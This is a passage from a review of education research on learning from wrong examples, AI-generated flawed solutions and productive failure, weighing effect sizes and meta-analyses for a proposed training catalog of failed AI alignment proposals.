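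Neither the order nor the choice of problems had a significant effect on test scores. Students who saw the wrong example first rated the material as harder, averaging 34.0 on a scale that ran to 42, against 31.1 for the others. Students who gave higher ratings tended to score lower on two of the three shortcuts. Wesenberg and colleagues read this as a sign that starting with errors can harm learning indirectly. But the students gave these ratings after attempting some of the test problems, so struggling with those problems may have led some to rate the material as harder.

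The one apparent benefit of starting with errors was that participants predicted their scores on the final problems more accurately. Those who saw the wrong examples first underestimated their scores by 12 percentage points, while those who saw the correct ones first underestimated theirs by 23. Together with Adams and colleagues' finding, this hints that working on mistakes may improve people's judgment of their own work. That would be valuable in a field where feedback is slow, but both results come from short mathematics lessons.

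### Diagnosing an AI's solutions at Purdue

Dickey, Mertzanidis and Psomas (2026), in *Is Solving Better Than Evaluating GenAI Solutions?*, used much harder material. Their 220 students were taking a third-year course at Purdue University in which they had to design algorithms and prove that they work. Each of six homework assignments had three ordinary exercises, the same for everyone, and a much harder fourth. To choose the fourth, the instructors tried problems on ChatGPT-4o several times and kept those it consistently got wrong or left incomplete.

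Dickey and colleagues let students name the people they usually worked with, then randomly assigned each of these working groups to one of two tasks. For the first three assignments, 111 students solved the hard exercise themselves. The other 109 gave it to ChatGPT and graded the result. They had to say whether the algorithm and its proof worked, point to any error, and argue whether it was minor or fatal, but they did not have to repair it. After the midterm exam, the two sets of students swapped tasks.

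One exercise asked for the longest roller coaster that could be built from spare parts without the track going below ground. Each part was a series of climbs and drops. The solution sorts the parts by how low they dip, then fills in a two-dimensional table, with one dimension for the part and one for the current height. ChatGPT failed to sort the parts and often used a one-dimensional table. The midterm then included a problem about trading strategies that looked quite different but could be solved similarly, by sorting the strategies by profit and then filling in a three-dimensional table. The final exam also had a matched question, based on a homework exercise about graphs.

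| Average score | Had evaluated AI solutions | Had solved the exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Midterm exam, out of 101 | 60.7 | 61.8 |
| Matched midterm question, out of 15 | 1.62 | 1.95 |
| Matched final exam question, out of 15 | 5.43 | 5.79 |

None of these differences is significant. The matched midterm question was too hard to be very informative, since at least half the students in each group scored zero. The matched question on the final is more informative, though students still found it difficult.

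The groups also differed very little on the final exam as a whole (d = −0.05), but by then both had done both tasks, so that number mostly compares the order in which they did them. The midterm is a cleaner comparison (d = −0.08). Its 95% confidence interval, the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 4.8 points worse for the evaluators to 2.6 points better, or about a third of a standard deviation worse to a fifth better. A large effect in either direction is therefore unlikely. But the groups had done only three of the hard exercises differently, each worth 10 of the 100 points on its assignment, so their homework may have differed too little to affect exam scores much.

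The students scored higher for criticizing solutions than for solving problems. On the graph exercise, evaluators averaged 6.4 out of 10 and solvers 3.0, although the graders used different criteria for the two tasks. On both exams, everyone then had to solve problems. Nobody tested whether the evaluators had become better at the skill they had practiced, finding flaws in an unfamiliar solution.

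In a survey after the final, 77% of students said the modified assignments had not changed how they studied. Dickey and colleagues suggest asking future evaluators to do more, such as identifying the first invalid step, constructing a counterexample and proposing a correction. They also warn that failing to find a difference does not prove the two tasks equivalent.

### Predicting what a robot will do

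Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, chose a subject closer to alignment. A robot's policy is the set of rules that determines its action in each situation. Narayan wanted people to work out the policies of two simulated robots by watching them, then predict the robots' behavior somewhere new. One robot was a taxi on a small grid that had to deliver a package while balancing the penalty for each move, the penalty for driving through mud, and the benefit of passing a recharging station. Plain colored shapes represented these features so that participants could not guess the rules from everyday knowledge. The other robot could pick up a skateboard that reduced the penalty for each move.

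Thirty-nine people recruited online watched the same demonstrations and then practiced in one of three ways. The 14 in the control group predicted the robot's path in a new setting. Another 13 also explained their predictions. The last 12 saw a wrong path, explained what was wrong with it, and then gave and explained the correct one. Narayan took the wrong paths from the most common mistakes participants made in an earlier study. Anyone who gave a wrong answer saw it next to the right one.

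Everyone took a test straight away, and 30 people returned 24 to 36 hours later for a second one. Narayan had predicted that wrong examples would produce the most correct paths, the smallest errors, the best retention on two measures, the highest ratings of improved understanding and the greatest mental effort. The data supported none of the six predictions. Differences between groups in the number of correct paths had p-values of 0.53 on the first test and 0.87 on the second.

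Even so, Narayan writes in the abstract that seeing incorrect demonstrations and explaining one's reasoning "improves retention of the policy over time". This claim is based on a trend in the average scores, which fell slightly between the two tests for the control group and rose slightly for the other two groups. The groups' changes did not differ significantly either (p = 0.59 for correct paths), and the second test included only 12, 8 and 10 people from the three groups. Later in the thesis, Narayan says that the study cannot settle the matter and estimates that a better one would need at least 20 people per group, and perhaps 40.

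If the trend were real, it would be at least partly due to explaining, because the size of people's errors fell most in the group that explained its predictions and never saw a wrong example. Some participants also gave very short or nonsensical explanations, so they may not have received much of the intended training.

### What the null results can rule out

A result that is not significant can mean that a method makes no difference or that the experiment was too small to detect one. A rough calculation helps to tell these apart. Chance alone will usually push the averages of two groups apart by about √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) standard deviations, where n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. This is the standard error. By the usual convention, a difference counts as significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an experiment to pass that mark in 80% of repetitions, the true effect has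 to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. The smallest effect that an experiment can reliably detect is therefore about

2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

The table applies this to the experiments that found no overall difference in learning. It assumes that Durkin's three groups were equal in size and, for Narayan, includes only the people who returned for the second test.

| Experiment | Groups compared | Smallest effect it could reliably detect |
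|---|---|---|
| Durkin, decimals, 2012 | 114 and 114 | 0.37 |
| Dickey and colleagues, algorithms | 109 and 111 | 0.38 |
| Wesenberg and colleagues, order of examples | 42 and 41 | 0.62 |
| Di Lonardo Burr and colleagues, fractions | 39 and 36 | 0.65 |
| Narayan, robot policies | 10 and 12 | 1.20 |

These figures are approximate, because adjusting for an earlier test makes an experiment more sensitive and assigning whole working groups, as at Purdue, makes it less so. Still, the figures show that some null results should count for much more than others. Narayan's second test could reliably have detected a benefit from wrong examples only if a random person who studied them would outscore a random person from the control group about 80% of the time. Hardly any teaching method works that well. The two largest experiments could have detected a moderate effect, but they would often have missed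 an effect of 0.2.

The same arithmetic casts some doubt on small experiments with positive results. With 37 students in each group, a simple comparison is significant only if the observed gap is at least 0.46 standard deviations. If the true effect is smaller than that, every significant result exaggerates it. A true effect of about 0.2 could therefore explain both of Durkin's experiments, the small one that found a benefit and the large one that did not.

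### Tasks with answer keys

These experiments are possible because the tasks are short and have known answers. Researchers can give two groups the same problems, change one feature of the examples, and grade everyone by the same standard within an hour or a few weeks. This method works well for testing whether correcting a mistake helps people solve similar problems later. On that narrower question, the results are mixed but lean toward a modest benefit, which is clearest when students explain the error and can also see or work out the right answer.

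Open research has no such answer key. A trainee has to choose a problem, decide whether an objection is fatal or repairable, and keep going for months without knowing whether a solution exists. Even the Purdue students, whose work was closest to this, knew that each exercise had a solution and that their graders knew it. No one in these experiments had to propose something new that an expert could not immediately mark right or wrong.

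The wrong examples also came from a different source than a catalog's would. Adams and colleagues based theirs on children's common misconceptions about decimals, and Narayan used the errors that earlier participants had made most often, so the learners saw mistakes they might well have made themselves. A catalog of published alignment proposals mostly contains the mistakes of experienced researchers, and a newcomer's first ideas may go wrong in much simpler ways. A training program could follow the experiments more closely by also collecting and annotating its own trainees' early proposals.

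## What the pooled results of these experiments show

Most of these experiments were too small to settle much on their own. A meta-analysis combines many of them by converting each result to an effect size and averaging the effect sizes, usually giving more weight to more precise results. Two recent meta-analyses cover incorrect worked examples, and they seem to disagree.

*A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto and colleagues, 2023) pooled 181 effect sizes from 55 studies. Students who studied worked examples of any kind did better in mathematics than students who didn't (g = 0.48). The benefit was larger in studies that used only correct examples than in studies that used wrong ones, alone or mixed with correct ones. *A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (Alemdag, Eichelmann and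 Narciss, 2025) pooled 177 effect sizes from 42 papers on wrong examples and found that they helped slightly (g = 0.136). Read alone, the first meta-analysis would probably lead a teacher to leave mistakes out of the lesson, while the second might lead them to include a few.

### Different comparison groups

With an effect of 0.48, a random student with worked examples has about a 63% chance of outscoring one without them, compared with 54% for an effect of 0.136. The University of Delaware, where Barbieri works, describes the larger effect as a gain of 18 percentile points, which means that the average student with examples would score higher than 68% of students without them.

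These numbers compare incorrect examples with different alternatives. Adler explains in *Worked Examples* that the control groups in Barbieri and colleagues' studies only solved problems, so 0.48 is the advantage of studying examples over practice. Alemdag and colleagues' 0.136 is an average over comparisons with practice and comparisons with correct examples, and only the comparisons with correct examples test whether mistakes teach better than successes.

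Both results could be true even if wrong examples teach slightly less than correct ones. For example, on a test with a standard deviation of 100 points, students who only practice might average 500, students given wrong examples 538, and students given correct examples 548. Correct examples would then beat practice by 0.48 standard deviations, while wrong examples would beat practice by 0.38 and lose to correct examples by 0.10. Pooling equal numbers of the two comparisons involving wrong examples would give an average of +0.14, almost exactly what Alemdag and colleagues found.

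The answer therefore depends on the mix of comparisons. Let e be the effect of wrong examples against correct ones, and s the share of comparisons that used practice instead. If correct examples beat practice by 0.48, wrong examples beat practice by e + 0.48, and the pooled average is

s(e + 0.48) + (1 − s)e = e + 0.48s = 0.136

The table solves this for several values of s. These are illustrations, not estimates.

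| Share of comparisons that used practice | Effect of wrong examples against correct ones | Chance that a learner with wrong examples scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| None | +0.14 | 54% |
| A quarter | +0.02 | 50% |
| Half | −0.10 | 47% |
| Three quarters | −0.22 | 44% |

The gap in these experiments may be smaller than 0.48. In Adams and colleagues' decimal lessons, for example, the students who practiced also got feedback, which makes practice harder to beat. With a gap of 0.2 and an even mix, wrong examples would still do slightly better than correct ones. But if correct examples beat practice at all, the average advantage of wrong examples over correct ones is at most about 0.136, apart from sampling error. So a program that replaced well-explained successes with well-explained mistakes should expect a small gain at best, and possibly a small loss.

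### Why the ranking of examples is uncertain

Barbieri and colleagues' finding that correct examples did better comes from comparing groups of studies that were not randomly assigned to use correct or incorrect examples. Any other difference between the groups could have produced the gap.

Explanation prompts are one likely candidate. Experiments with wrong examples often ask students to explain the error, and Barbieri and colleagues also found smaller benefits in studies that used such prompts. Their pool includes an algebra trial that Barbieri and Silla later reanalyzed in *Evoking learning by examples through reducing misconceptions and highlighting procedures* (2023). In that trial, all three groups with examples answered explanation prompts, while the control group had neither examples nor prompts. The trial can therefore show that examples and prompts together beat practice, but not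 how much each contributed.

The pool is also missing some of the experiments most relevant to a catalog's designer, those that directly compare one set of examples with another. Barbieri and colleagues' reference list marks the studies they included, and Große and Renkl's probability experiment, Heemsoth and Heinze's fractions lessons and the 74-student decimal experiment are unmarked. None of the three had a group that only solved problems, which probably explains why they didn't qualify.

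An earlier version of the analysis gives another reason for caution. *A Meta-Analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Clerjuste, Chawla and colleagues, 2022) pooled 49 studies and found an average effect of 0.43, with no significant difference between types of example. Only seven of the 40 articles it covered used incorrect examples. If the ranking of correct and incorrect examples appeared only when the pool grew from 49 studies to 55, it may depend on a few studies or on how the team grouped them.

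### Whether learners should explain the examples

The meta-analyses disagree more sharply about self-explanation prompts, such as Adler's example, "Why did they multiply the two probabilities?" Barbieri and colleagues found that worked examples helped less in studies that used these prompts. Alemdag and colleagues found that wrong examples helped more when learners had to explain the error or were given an explanation of it.

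*Inducing self-explanation* (Bisra, 2020) has the broadest evidence on self-explanation prompts. The thesis adapts a meta-analysis that Bisra and colleagues published in 2018, which covered 69 comparisons and 5,917 learners in subjects from mathematics to social science. The prompts helped, with an average effect size of 0.55, but the benefit varied with what the comparison group did and what the prompts asked for.

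| Comparison | Number of results | g | Chance that a prompted learner scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 69 | 0.55 | 65% |
| Other group got no extra explanation | 41 | 0.67 | 68% |
| Other group got a written or spoken explanation | 6 | 0.35 | 60% |
| Learners were reading a text | 14 | 0.79 | 71% |
| Learners were studying worked examples | 8 | 0.36 | 60% |
| Prompts asked them to justify someone else's choice | 8 | 0.43 | 62% |
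| Prompts asked about their own planning or performance | 3 | 0.19 | 55% |

Clearing House Unterricht's *Self-explanation as a learning strategy* (2023) lists the type of comparison group and the type of explanation as significant influences on the effect, but not the learning task, so the lower figure for worked examples may be due to chance. Justifying someone else's choice is probably the closest match to explaining why another researcher's proposal failed. Its effect of 0.43 is respectable but comes from only eight results. None of this shows that learners should explain wrong choices rather than right ones.

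Bisra provides the most direct evidence on whether to add prompts. About 90% of the studies randomly assigned individual learners to a group, so the prompted and unprompted learners within each of those studies should have been similar. Barbieri and colleagues compared studies that used prompts with other studies that didn't, which is a much weaker test. Their result doesn't establish that adding a question to an example usually makes it worse.

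Prompts could still do harm. According to Learning and the Brain's *Using “Worked Examples” in Mathematics Instruction*, Barbieri and colleagues suspect that many students wrote poor explanations that carried over their old misconceptions. A trainee could likewise write that the diamond proposal failed because the evaluators were careless. The trainee would then have practiced the wrong lesson, and would keep it unless a note or a teacher corrected it.

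Explaining also takes time. In the 16 studies where Bisra could tell that the prompted group spent longer on the task, the benefit averaged 0.72, compared with 0.41 in the five where both groups took equally long. The difference isn't significant, and most studies didn't report the times, but it suggests that some of the benefit could come from extra study. In a class with a fixed timetable, each explanation displaces another example or problem. Barbieri told the University of Delaware that most of the studies in the worked-example pool took place in classrooms. Rittle-Johnson, Durkin and Loehr (2017), in *Promoting self-explanation to improve mathematics learning*, found small to moderate gains from prompts on immediate tests but were less sure that prompts reliably help in classrooms.

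Right and wrong examples may also differ in how much they need explaining. A student can copy the steps of a correct solution and get the next problem right without knowing why they work, but a wrong example is of little use to a student who never finds out what the error was. Prompts to explain could therefore be a distraction with correct examples and nearly essential with wrong ones. This explanation is consistent with both meta-analyses, but confirming it would take an experiment that varied both the examples and the prompts.

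Alemdag and colleagues' result also covers explanations from a teacher, so an annotated failure in a catalog would qualify even if the reader wrote nothing. Bisra's six comparisons suggest that writing an explanation teaches more than receiving one, at least when learners can write a decent one. Bisra also describes an experiment by Cho and Jonassen in which learners did best when they compared their own explanations with the instructor's. That adds to the case for having readers commit to a judgment before they see the note.

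### When mistakes are most likely to help

In 2025, Dieterich, Rumann and Rodemer reviewed 40 studies from mathematics, science and medicine to find out when wrong examples help people learn. *Wrong answers, right learning*, a teaching guide from the University of Maine at Presque Isle, summarizes their conclusions. Wrong examples can teach both what to do and what to avoid, but the benefit depends heavily on the accompanying prompts and feedback, the complexity of the task, and the learner's prior knowledge. The guide recommends asking students "How would you fix it?" as well as why a step is wrong, and introducing more error analysis as they gain expertise.

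The advice about expertise is sensible, but the pooled evidence for it is weaker than cognitive load theory would suggest. Adler reports that Barbieri and colleagues found no consistent link between prior knowledge and the benefit of worked examples. In some of their studies, students who knew more gained more; in others, students who knew less did; and in others there was no difference. Adler suggests that wrong examples might suit weaker students best, since they are the ones likely to make the mistakes shown. This evidence doesn't justify keeping beginners away from failed proposals, though there is good reason to give them simpler ones with fuller notes.

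"How would you fix it?" is harder to answer in alignment, because nobody can yet fully repair the diamond proposal. But a trainee can still say which assumption a repair would have to remove, and a teacher can grade that answer.

The wording of prompts also affects how learners respond to errors. *Learning from errors and failure in educational contexts* (Narciss and Alemdag, 2024) reviews two experiments by Tulis and Dresel with university students. Telling students that errors are good for learning changed their beliefs only briefly. Prompts about how to react to a particular error looked more promising because they increased persistence or effort, depending on the prompt. But neither approach produced significantly larger gains in knowledge than no prompts, so trainees who are encouraged to welcome failure still need failures explained to them.

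### How widely the results vary

An average can hide settings where a method does harm. Clerjuste and colleagues' 185 effect sizes ran from −1.80 to 4.66, and 41 were negative. Taken literally, 4.66 would mean that a student with worked examples outscored a student without them more than 99.9% of the time. An effect that large is probably due more to that particular test than to the teaching.

Meta-analysts describe such variation with I², the share of the spread between results that goes beyond what chance alone would produce. It was 94% for Clerjuste and colleagues and 65% for Bisra. Bisra's numbers also allow a rough estimate of how much the true effect of prompts varies from one setting to another. The average has a standard error of 0.050 and comes from 69 results. If all the results count equally, their standard deviation is about

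0.050 × √69 ≈ 0.42

Since 65% of the variance is real, the true effects have a standard deviation of about 0.33 (√0.65 × 0.42). If they follow a normal curve, 95% of them lie between −0.1 and 1.2. The confidence interval for the average runs from 0.45 to 0.65, so we know the average far more precisely than the effect in any one classroom.

Variation between settings matters more for wrong examples because their average effect, 0.136, is so close to zero. If their effects varied as much as those of prompts, learners would do worse with wrong examples in about a third of settings. An alignment program is very different from a middle school algebra class, so its designers can't assume that wrong examples would help their learners as much as they do on average.

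### Studies that nobody published

Researchers are more likely to publish an experiment that found an effect, which can inflate a pooled average. Bisra calculated that it would take 274 missing studies with no effect to bring the average benefit of prompts below 0.1, and concluded that publication bias was not a plausible threat. This is more reassuring about whether prompts help than about how much they help, because far fewer missing studies could noticeably lower the average. The calculation also assumes that the missing studies found no effect. If some had found harm, it would take fewer than 274 to bring the average below 0.1.

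By the same arithmetic, the pooled benefit of wrong examples is less robust. If every paper counted equally, 15 more papers averaging zero would lower Alemdag and colleagues' 0.136 to 0.1, and another 42 would take it below 0.06. Barbieri and colleagues searched for unpublished work to try to limit the problem, and their pool includes several doctoral dissertations. Durkin's two decimal experiments show why this matters, since only the smaller one, which found a benefit, was published in a journal.

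## Letting learners fail first: experiments on productive failure

Most of the experiments so far had learners study other people's mistakes. In productive failure, learners make their own mistakes by trying a problem they don't yet know how to solve before a teacher explains the solution. Manu Kapur, who developed the method, has also tested a version in which students study other people's failed attempts before the explanation. That version is among the closest experimental tests of a catalog of failed proposals.

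### A lesson about three strikers

Kapur's best-known lesson teaches standard deviation to students who have never heard of it. In the problem, which Kapur and Roll give in full in *Productive Failure*, a football club wants to sign a consistent striker and has three candidates. Students see how many goals each one scored in 20 seasons and have to devise a formula for consistency. Comparing averages or ranges doesn't help, because all three players average 14 goals a season, with a worst season of 9 and a best of 19.

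*Classroom-based Experiments in Productive Failure* (Kapur and Bielaczyc, 2011) describes the methods students invent without help. The students compare averages, draw graphs, count how often a player hits his average, or add up the changes from one season to the next. The table applies four measures of this kind, and then the standard deviation, to the strikers' goals.

| Measure | Arwen | Backhand | Right | Weakness |
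|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between best and worst seasons | 10 | 10 | 10 | Ignores the other 18 seasons |
| Seasons with exactly 14 goals | 4 | 6 | 2 | Ignores how far the other seasons are from 14 |
| Sum of season-to-season changes | 0 | 2 | 5 | Rises and falls cancel out |
| Average size of season-to-season changes | 4.4 | 2.8 | 4.8 | Depends on the order of the seasons |
| Standard deviation | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3.4 | One extreme season can raise it a lot |

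On the third measure Arwen looks perfectly consistent, but only because he scored 14 goals in both his first season and his last. A group that notices this might ignore the plus and minus signs and average the sizes of the changes. Arwen then looks almost as erratic as Right, because his good and bad seasons alternate. If each player's seasons ran from worst to best, all three players would get the same score. The standard deviation avoids both problems by starting from each season's distance from the player's average. It squares the distances so that they can't cancel, averages the squares and takes the square root.

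*Learning from productive failure* (Kapur, 2015) describes a trial of this lesson with 133 ninth-graders. In the productive failure classes, groups of three worked on the strikers for two 50-minute periods without mathematical hints. The groups came up with about six measures each, but none found the standard deviation. In the third period the teacher compared their measures and then worked through the standard formula, and in the fourth the students practiced using it. The other classes had the same teacher and amount of time, but learned the formula from worked examples before they saw the strikers.

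On a test the next day, both groups calculated standard deviations about equally well. The students who had failed first better understood why the formula looks the way it does, and were better at adapting it to a kind of problem they hadn't been taught. Students who had invented more measures also learned more, although this is only a correlation.

### Why failing might prepare people to learn

Researchers usually give three reasons why letting students fail first might work. Trying the problem brings relevant knowledge to mind, such as what an average is. Seeing their attempts fall short makes students aware of a gap in what they know. Comparing their attempts with the formula then draws their attention to the features that matter.

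Kapur and Bielaczyc list ten such features for the standard deviation, including why the distances have to be positive and why the sum is divided by the number of seasons. If students need to learn these features, a teacher could perhaps just explain them. Kapur and Bielaczyc tested this in two of their experiments, using questions that asked students to evaluate flawed measures. Students who had ordinary teaching first averaged 3.0 out of 10, and students who failed first averaged 6.1. In a later experiment, the teacher explained all ten features, and the averages were 3.6 for students who were taught first and 4.4 for students who failed first.

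The remaining difference was much smaller but still significant, and there was no significant difference on the other kinds of question. The two experiments used different classes, so the comparison between them is rough. But it suggests that a thorough explanation can provide much of what students get from failing, which is encouraging for anyone writing notes for a catalog.

### The pooled results

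*When Problem Solving Followed by Instruction Works* (Sinha and Kapur, 2021) pooled 166 comparisons from 53 studies. Students who tried problems before being taught did better than students who were taught first (g = 0.36, 95% confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51). A random student who tried problems first would outscore a random student who was taught first about 60% of the time.

That figure covers understanding of concepts and transfer to new problems. The effect on carrying out procedures was almost zero (g = −0.03). The benefit of failing first grew with age, and among second- to fifth-graders the average slightly favored teaching first. Most of the students were in sixth to tenth grade or at university, and Sinha and Kapur found too few studies of postgraduates and professionals to say much about them.

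An ETH Zurich news release, *Those who fail productively are all the wiser* (2021), reports on a university course that offered optional exercises of this kind before the lectures. About 60% of the students did them, and their success rate was 20 percent higher than the usual 55%. But these students volunteered for extra work, so they may have been more likely to pass anyway.

One of Sinha and Kapur's less publicized results is more worrying for alignment training. For general skills, such as designing a fair experiment, learners did better on average when they were taught first. Sinha and Kapur suggest that learners practicing a general skill often can't tell which of their actions are failures. Looking for counterexamples is arguably a general skill too, and a trainee who hasn't learned it may not notice that an attempt has gone wrong.

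The effect was larger, between 0.37 and 0.58, in studies that followed the design's principles, for example by having students work in groups or having the teacher build on their solutions. It is hard to say whether the principles caused the larger effect, because the studies that followed them most closely tended to have the weakest controls. Studies that randomly assigned students met about 32% of the principles on average, while studies that compared existing classes, often with other differences between the lessons, met about 77%.

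When Sinha and Kapur corrected for publication bias, their estimate of the effect rose from 0.36 to 0.87, an oddly large increase for such a correction. Their method uses only statistically significant results, so when effects vary between studies, it mostly reflects the studies that succeeded. The original 0.36 is safer, and it fits *Learning from failure* (Darabi, Arrington and Sayilir, 2018), an earlier and much smaller analysis that found a moderate benefit across 12 studies.

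Only one study in Sinha and Kapur's pool separately measured negative knowledge, or knowledge of what doesn't work. For a catalog's designer, this is the biggest omission, because productive failure could teach such knowledge better or worse than its average effect suggests.

### One's own failures and other people's

A program can't give every trainee a week to fail at every important problem, so it matters whether trainees learn as well from other people's failures as from their own. Kapur calls learning from other people's failures "vicarious failure".

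Kapur and Bielaczyc's version involved 54 students in two ninth-grade classes. One class invented measures for the strikers as usual. The other spent the same two periods on seven measures that earlier students had often produced, which the researchers had rewritten as clear worked examples. Small groups had to judge whether each one was a good measure of consistency, give reasons, and then rank all seven. The teacher and a research assistant checked that every group understood the measures and helped those that didn't. Both classes then had the same lesson on the standard formula.

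| Type of question | Invented their own measures | Evaluated other students' measures |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating a standard deviation | 9.6 | 9.4 |
| Analyzing data | 9.8 | 9.3 |
| Evaluating flawed measures | 4.8 | 3.4 |
| Transfer to a related problem | 7.5 | 5.1 |

Only the last two rows show a significant difference. In the first two, nearly everyone got close to full marks. The result in the third row is the most surprising. The second class had spent two periods criticizing flawed measures, yet it did worse on a nearly identical task than the class that had spent the time inventing them. But there was only one class in each group, so the two classes may have differed in other ways.

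Kapur then ran a larger comparison with 136 eighth-graders in two schools, again assigning whole classes. Students in the vicarious group evaluated six failed solutions, the average number that groups invented. The results were similar, with students who had invented their own failed solutions doing better on concepts and transfer and no worse on procedures. They also reported more mental effort and more interest in learning the right answer, which might partly explain their better scores.

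*Productive Failure in Learning Math* then reported a randomized experiment in which students worked alone. According to Kapur, those who generated solutions again learned the most, but those who studied other people's failures still learned more than those who were taught first. This is probably the productive failure literature's best experimental support for a catalog of mistakes. It also supports having learners study the mistakes before they are taught the correct solution, since the experiment used that order.

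Hartmann, van Gog and Rummel (2020) have since questioned whether people need to fail in person. In *Do examples of failure effectively prepare students for learning from subsequent instruction?*, they found that other people's failures did prepare students for a lesson, and worked better when students saw themselves as similar to the person failing. This is another reason for a catalog to include other beginners' attempts.

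The team's next experiment took place in nine German secondary school classes and included 173 students in the analysis. The researchers randomly assigned each student to one of three activities lasting 45 minutes:

- inventing measures of consistency on a tablet;
- watching a recording of another student inventing six measures while thinking aloud;
- looking at pictures of the same six measures.

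Within a week, all the students had the same lesson, which compared typical failed measures with a correct one. Those who had watched the recording then showed a better grasp of the concept than those who had made their own attempts. The advantage was clear only for students who had scored at least about 4.5 out of 10 on a pretest of relevant knowledge. Students who had seen only the pictures did not differ significantly from the other two groups combined.

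This seems to contradict Kapur, but the students who worked alone failed rather badly. They produced about three measures each, and their best attempts contained on average one of the four components of the correct formula. The student in the recording produced six measures, the best of which contained two components. Students who watched the recording therefore saw more failures, and more instructive ones, than most of those who worked alone produced. The comparison may be unfair as a test of theory, but it is realistic for a training program, because whoever compiles a catalog can choose the failures.

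The experiment also casts doubt on one proposed mechanism, awareness of knowledge gaps. Students who had made their own attempts were the most aware of gaps in their knowledge, but they didn't learn the most. Across all three groups, awareness of a gap wasn't significantly related to scores on the concept. Knowing that something is missing may not help students much if they can't tell what it is.

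In *Productive versus vicarious failure* (2022), the same researchers again compared making attempts with seeing another student's attempts, and found the two equally effective. The experiments don't settle which is better, but they all show that failures can prepare people for an explanation, even someone else's failures.

An annotated catalog labels its examples as mistakes, but in the German experiment, as in Kapur's, nobody told students beforehand that the solutions they were studying had failed. They had to work out the weaknesses themselves, and the explanation came later. A catalog used this way would at first withhold both its notes and the fact that the solutions had failed.

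Most of these experiments also compare ways of using failure, so they can't show whether failures teach better than successes. Darabi and colleagues describe an exception, a 2013 experiment by Tawfik and Jonassen. Students wrote an argument and could consult cases from the same field, either successes or failures. Those with the failure cases wrote better arguments overall, with better counterclaims and rebuttals. Raising and answering objections is much closer to alignment research than calculating with decimals, so this result is worth replicating. Tawfik and colleagues later acknowledged there was little evidence on learning from cases of this kind.

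### Whether to help with the first attempt

Most of the evidence suggests that helping learners make better attempts before a lesson doesn't teach them more. *From problem-solving to sensemaking* (2021), a working paper from ETH Zurich, pooled 118 comparisons from 33 articles. Some compared unaided attempts with attempts that came with hints or other support, known as scaffolding. Scaffolding made no significant difference to what students learned from the lesson afterward (g = −0.08, with a confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.04). The interval rules out a large effect, and a second analysis found a 99% chance that the difference was smaller than 0.2.

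In one experiment that Kapur describes, Katharina Loibl and Nikol Rummel gave some students hints, such as a counterexample that showed where their measure went wrong. A partner might do the same in a builder-breaker exercise, where people alternate between proposing a solution and attacking it. The hints led to better measures but not to significantly better learning. Kapur suggests that good and bad attempts are both useful once a teacher compares them with the correct formula.

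*Problem-Solving Followed by Instruction* (2020), a doctoral thesis from ETH Zurich, tested hints that steered students toward poor solutions. These students seemed to learn more than students steered toward good ones, and both groups did better than students with no hints. This last result doesn't fit the pooled average, so building a course around it would be premature. Still, the thesis raises the possibility that teachers should choose failures for what they reveal instead of waiting for trainees to come across them.

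The working paper also compared trying a problem before a lesson with doing other activities first. Trying the problem had a modest advantage that was not significant (g = 0.22, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.51). These experiments therefore don't show whether a program would lose little or a moderate amount by asking trainees to study something instead of inventing it.

### The case for teaching first

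Cognitive load theory predicts that beginners will learn more if the teaching comes first. Ashman, Kalyuga and Sweller (2019), in *Problem-solving or Explicit Instruction*, argue that many experiments on productive failure do not test this prediction fairly, because they changed more than the order of teaching and problem solving. In one, different teachers taught the two groups. In Kapur's randomized experiment the order was the main difference, but students who were taught the formula first then had to spend a long time solving a single problem in several ways. Few teachers would choose to do that, so productive failure may have beaten an unusually weak alternative. The same objection applies to the finding that vicarious failure beats being taught first.

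Ashman and colleagues ran two randomized experiments with children aged about ten. The children had to identify the most energy-efficient light bulb by calculating the share of electrical energy each bulb turned into light. The researchers counted eight interdependent pieces of information in a correct solution, about twice what working memory can handle. Cognitive load researchers call this high "element interactivity".

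In the first experiment, 64 children had the lesson either before or after the problems. Those taught first did better on similar problems, but there was no difference on transfer problems. The second experiment added a step to the calculation, and its 71 children did better on both kinds of problem if they were taught first. Ashman and colleagues also cite several experiments that presented a worked example either before or after a problem. In all of them, the example worked better when it came first.

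One reply from defenders of productive failure is that these tests often leave out much of the design, so they show only that a problem followed by a lesson can fail. This is fair when the lesson is a single worked example and no teacher discusses the learner's attempt. But the reply can also become an excuse for dismissing any critic's result. Sinha and Kapur's own analysis gives some reason to be suspicious of it. In studies lasting only a few hours, closer adherence to the design went with slightly smaller effects, although this trend just missed statistical significance.

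Age is probably a better reply, because Ashman and colleagues tested participants in the age group where Sinha and Kapur also found no benefit from failing first. The two results are therefore compatible. Kapur and Bielaczyc add that students who already know about averages and graphs can use them without straining working memory. That would explain how teenagers who had never heard of standard deviation could invent seven ways of measuring consistency.

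The two sides have moved closer together on this point. Chen and Kalyuga (2020) suggest in *Exploring factors influencing the effectiveness of explicit instruction first and problem-solving first* that the better order may depend on element interactivity, among other things. Zhang and Sweller (2024) likewise argue in *Instructional sequences in science teaching* that the use of investigations should depend on how complex the subject is for the student. By this standard, a trainee who has never trained a model should probably hear an explanation of the diamond problem first. Someone who already understands rewards and training data could try to solve it before reading anything.

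More recent evidence suggests the method may not carry over even to nearby subjects. Loibl and Leuders (2025) tried it with Bayesian reasoning, or how far new evidence should change a probability. Building the lesson on typical student solutions did not help students connect their own partial ideas with what the teacher introduced. Sinha and Kapur had found that building on student solutions was one of the features most closely associated with success.

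### When nobody has the formula

The strikers lesson builds up to a formula that the teacher already knows. Kapur does not expect students to discover it, and thinks they are unlikely to learn much from exploring a problem if they never get the lesson that follows. Knowing the formula, the teacher can say exactly what each attempt is missing. No one can do this for the diamond problem, because it is still unsolved.

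Alignment also lacks the intuitive feedback that helps students before the lesson starts. Kapur and Roll recommend problems in which students can judge their own attempts this way. For example, a measure that rates an obviously erratic striker as consistent feels wrong, even to a student who can't fix it. But the plan to reward answers that evaluators judge true feels right, so a trainee could work on it all afternoon without experiencing failure.

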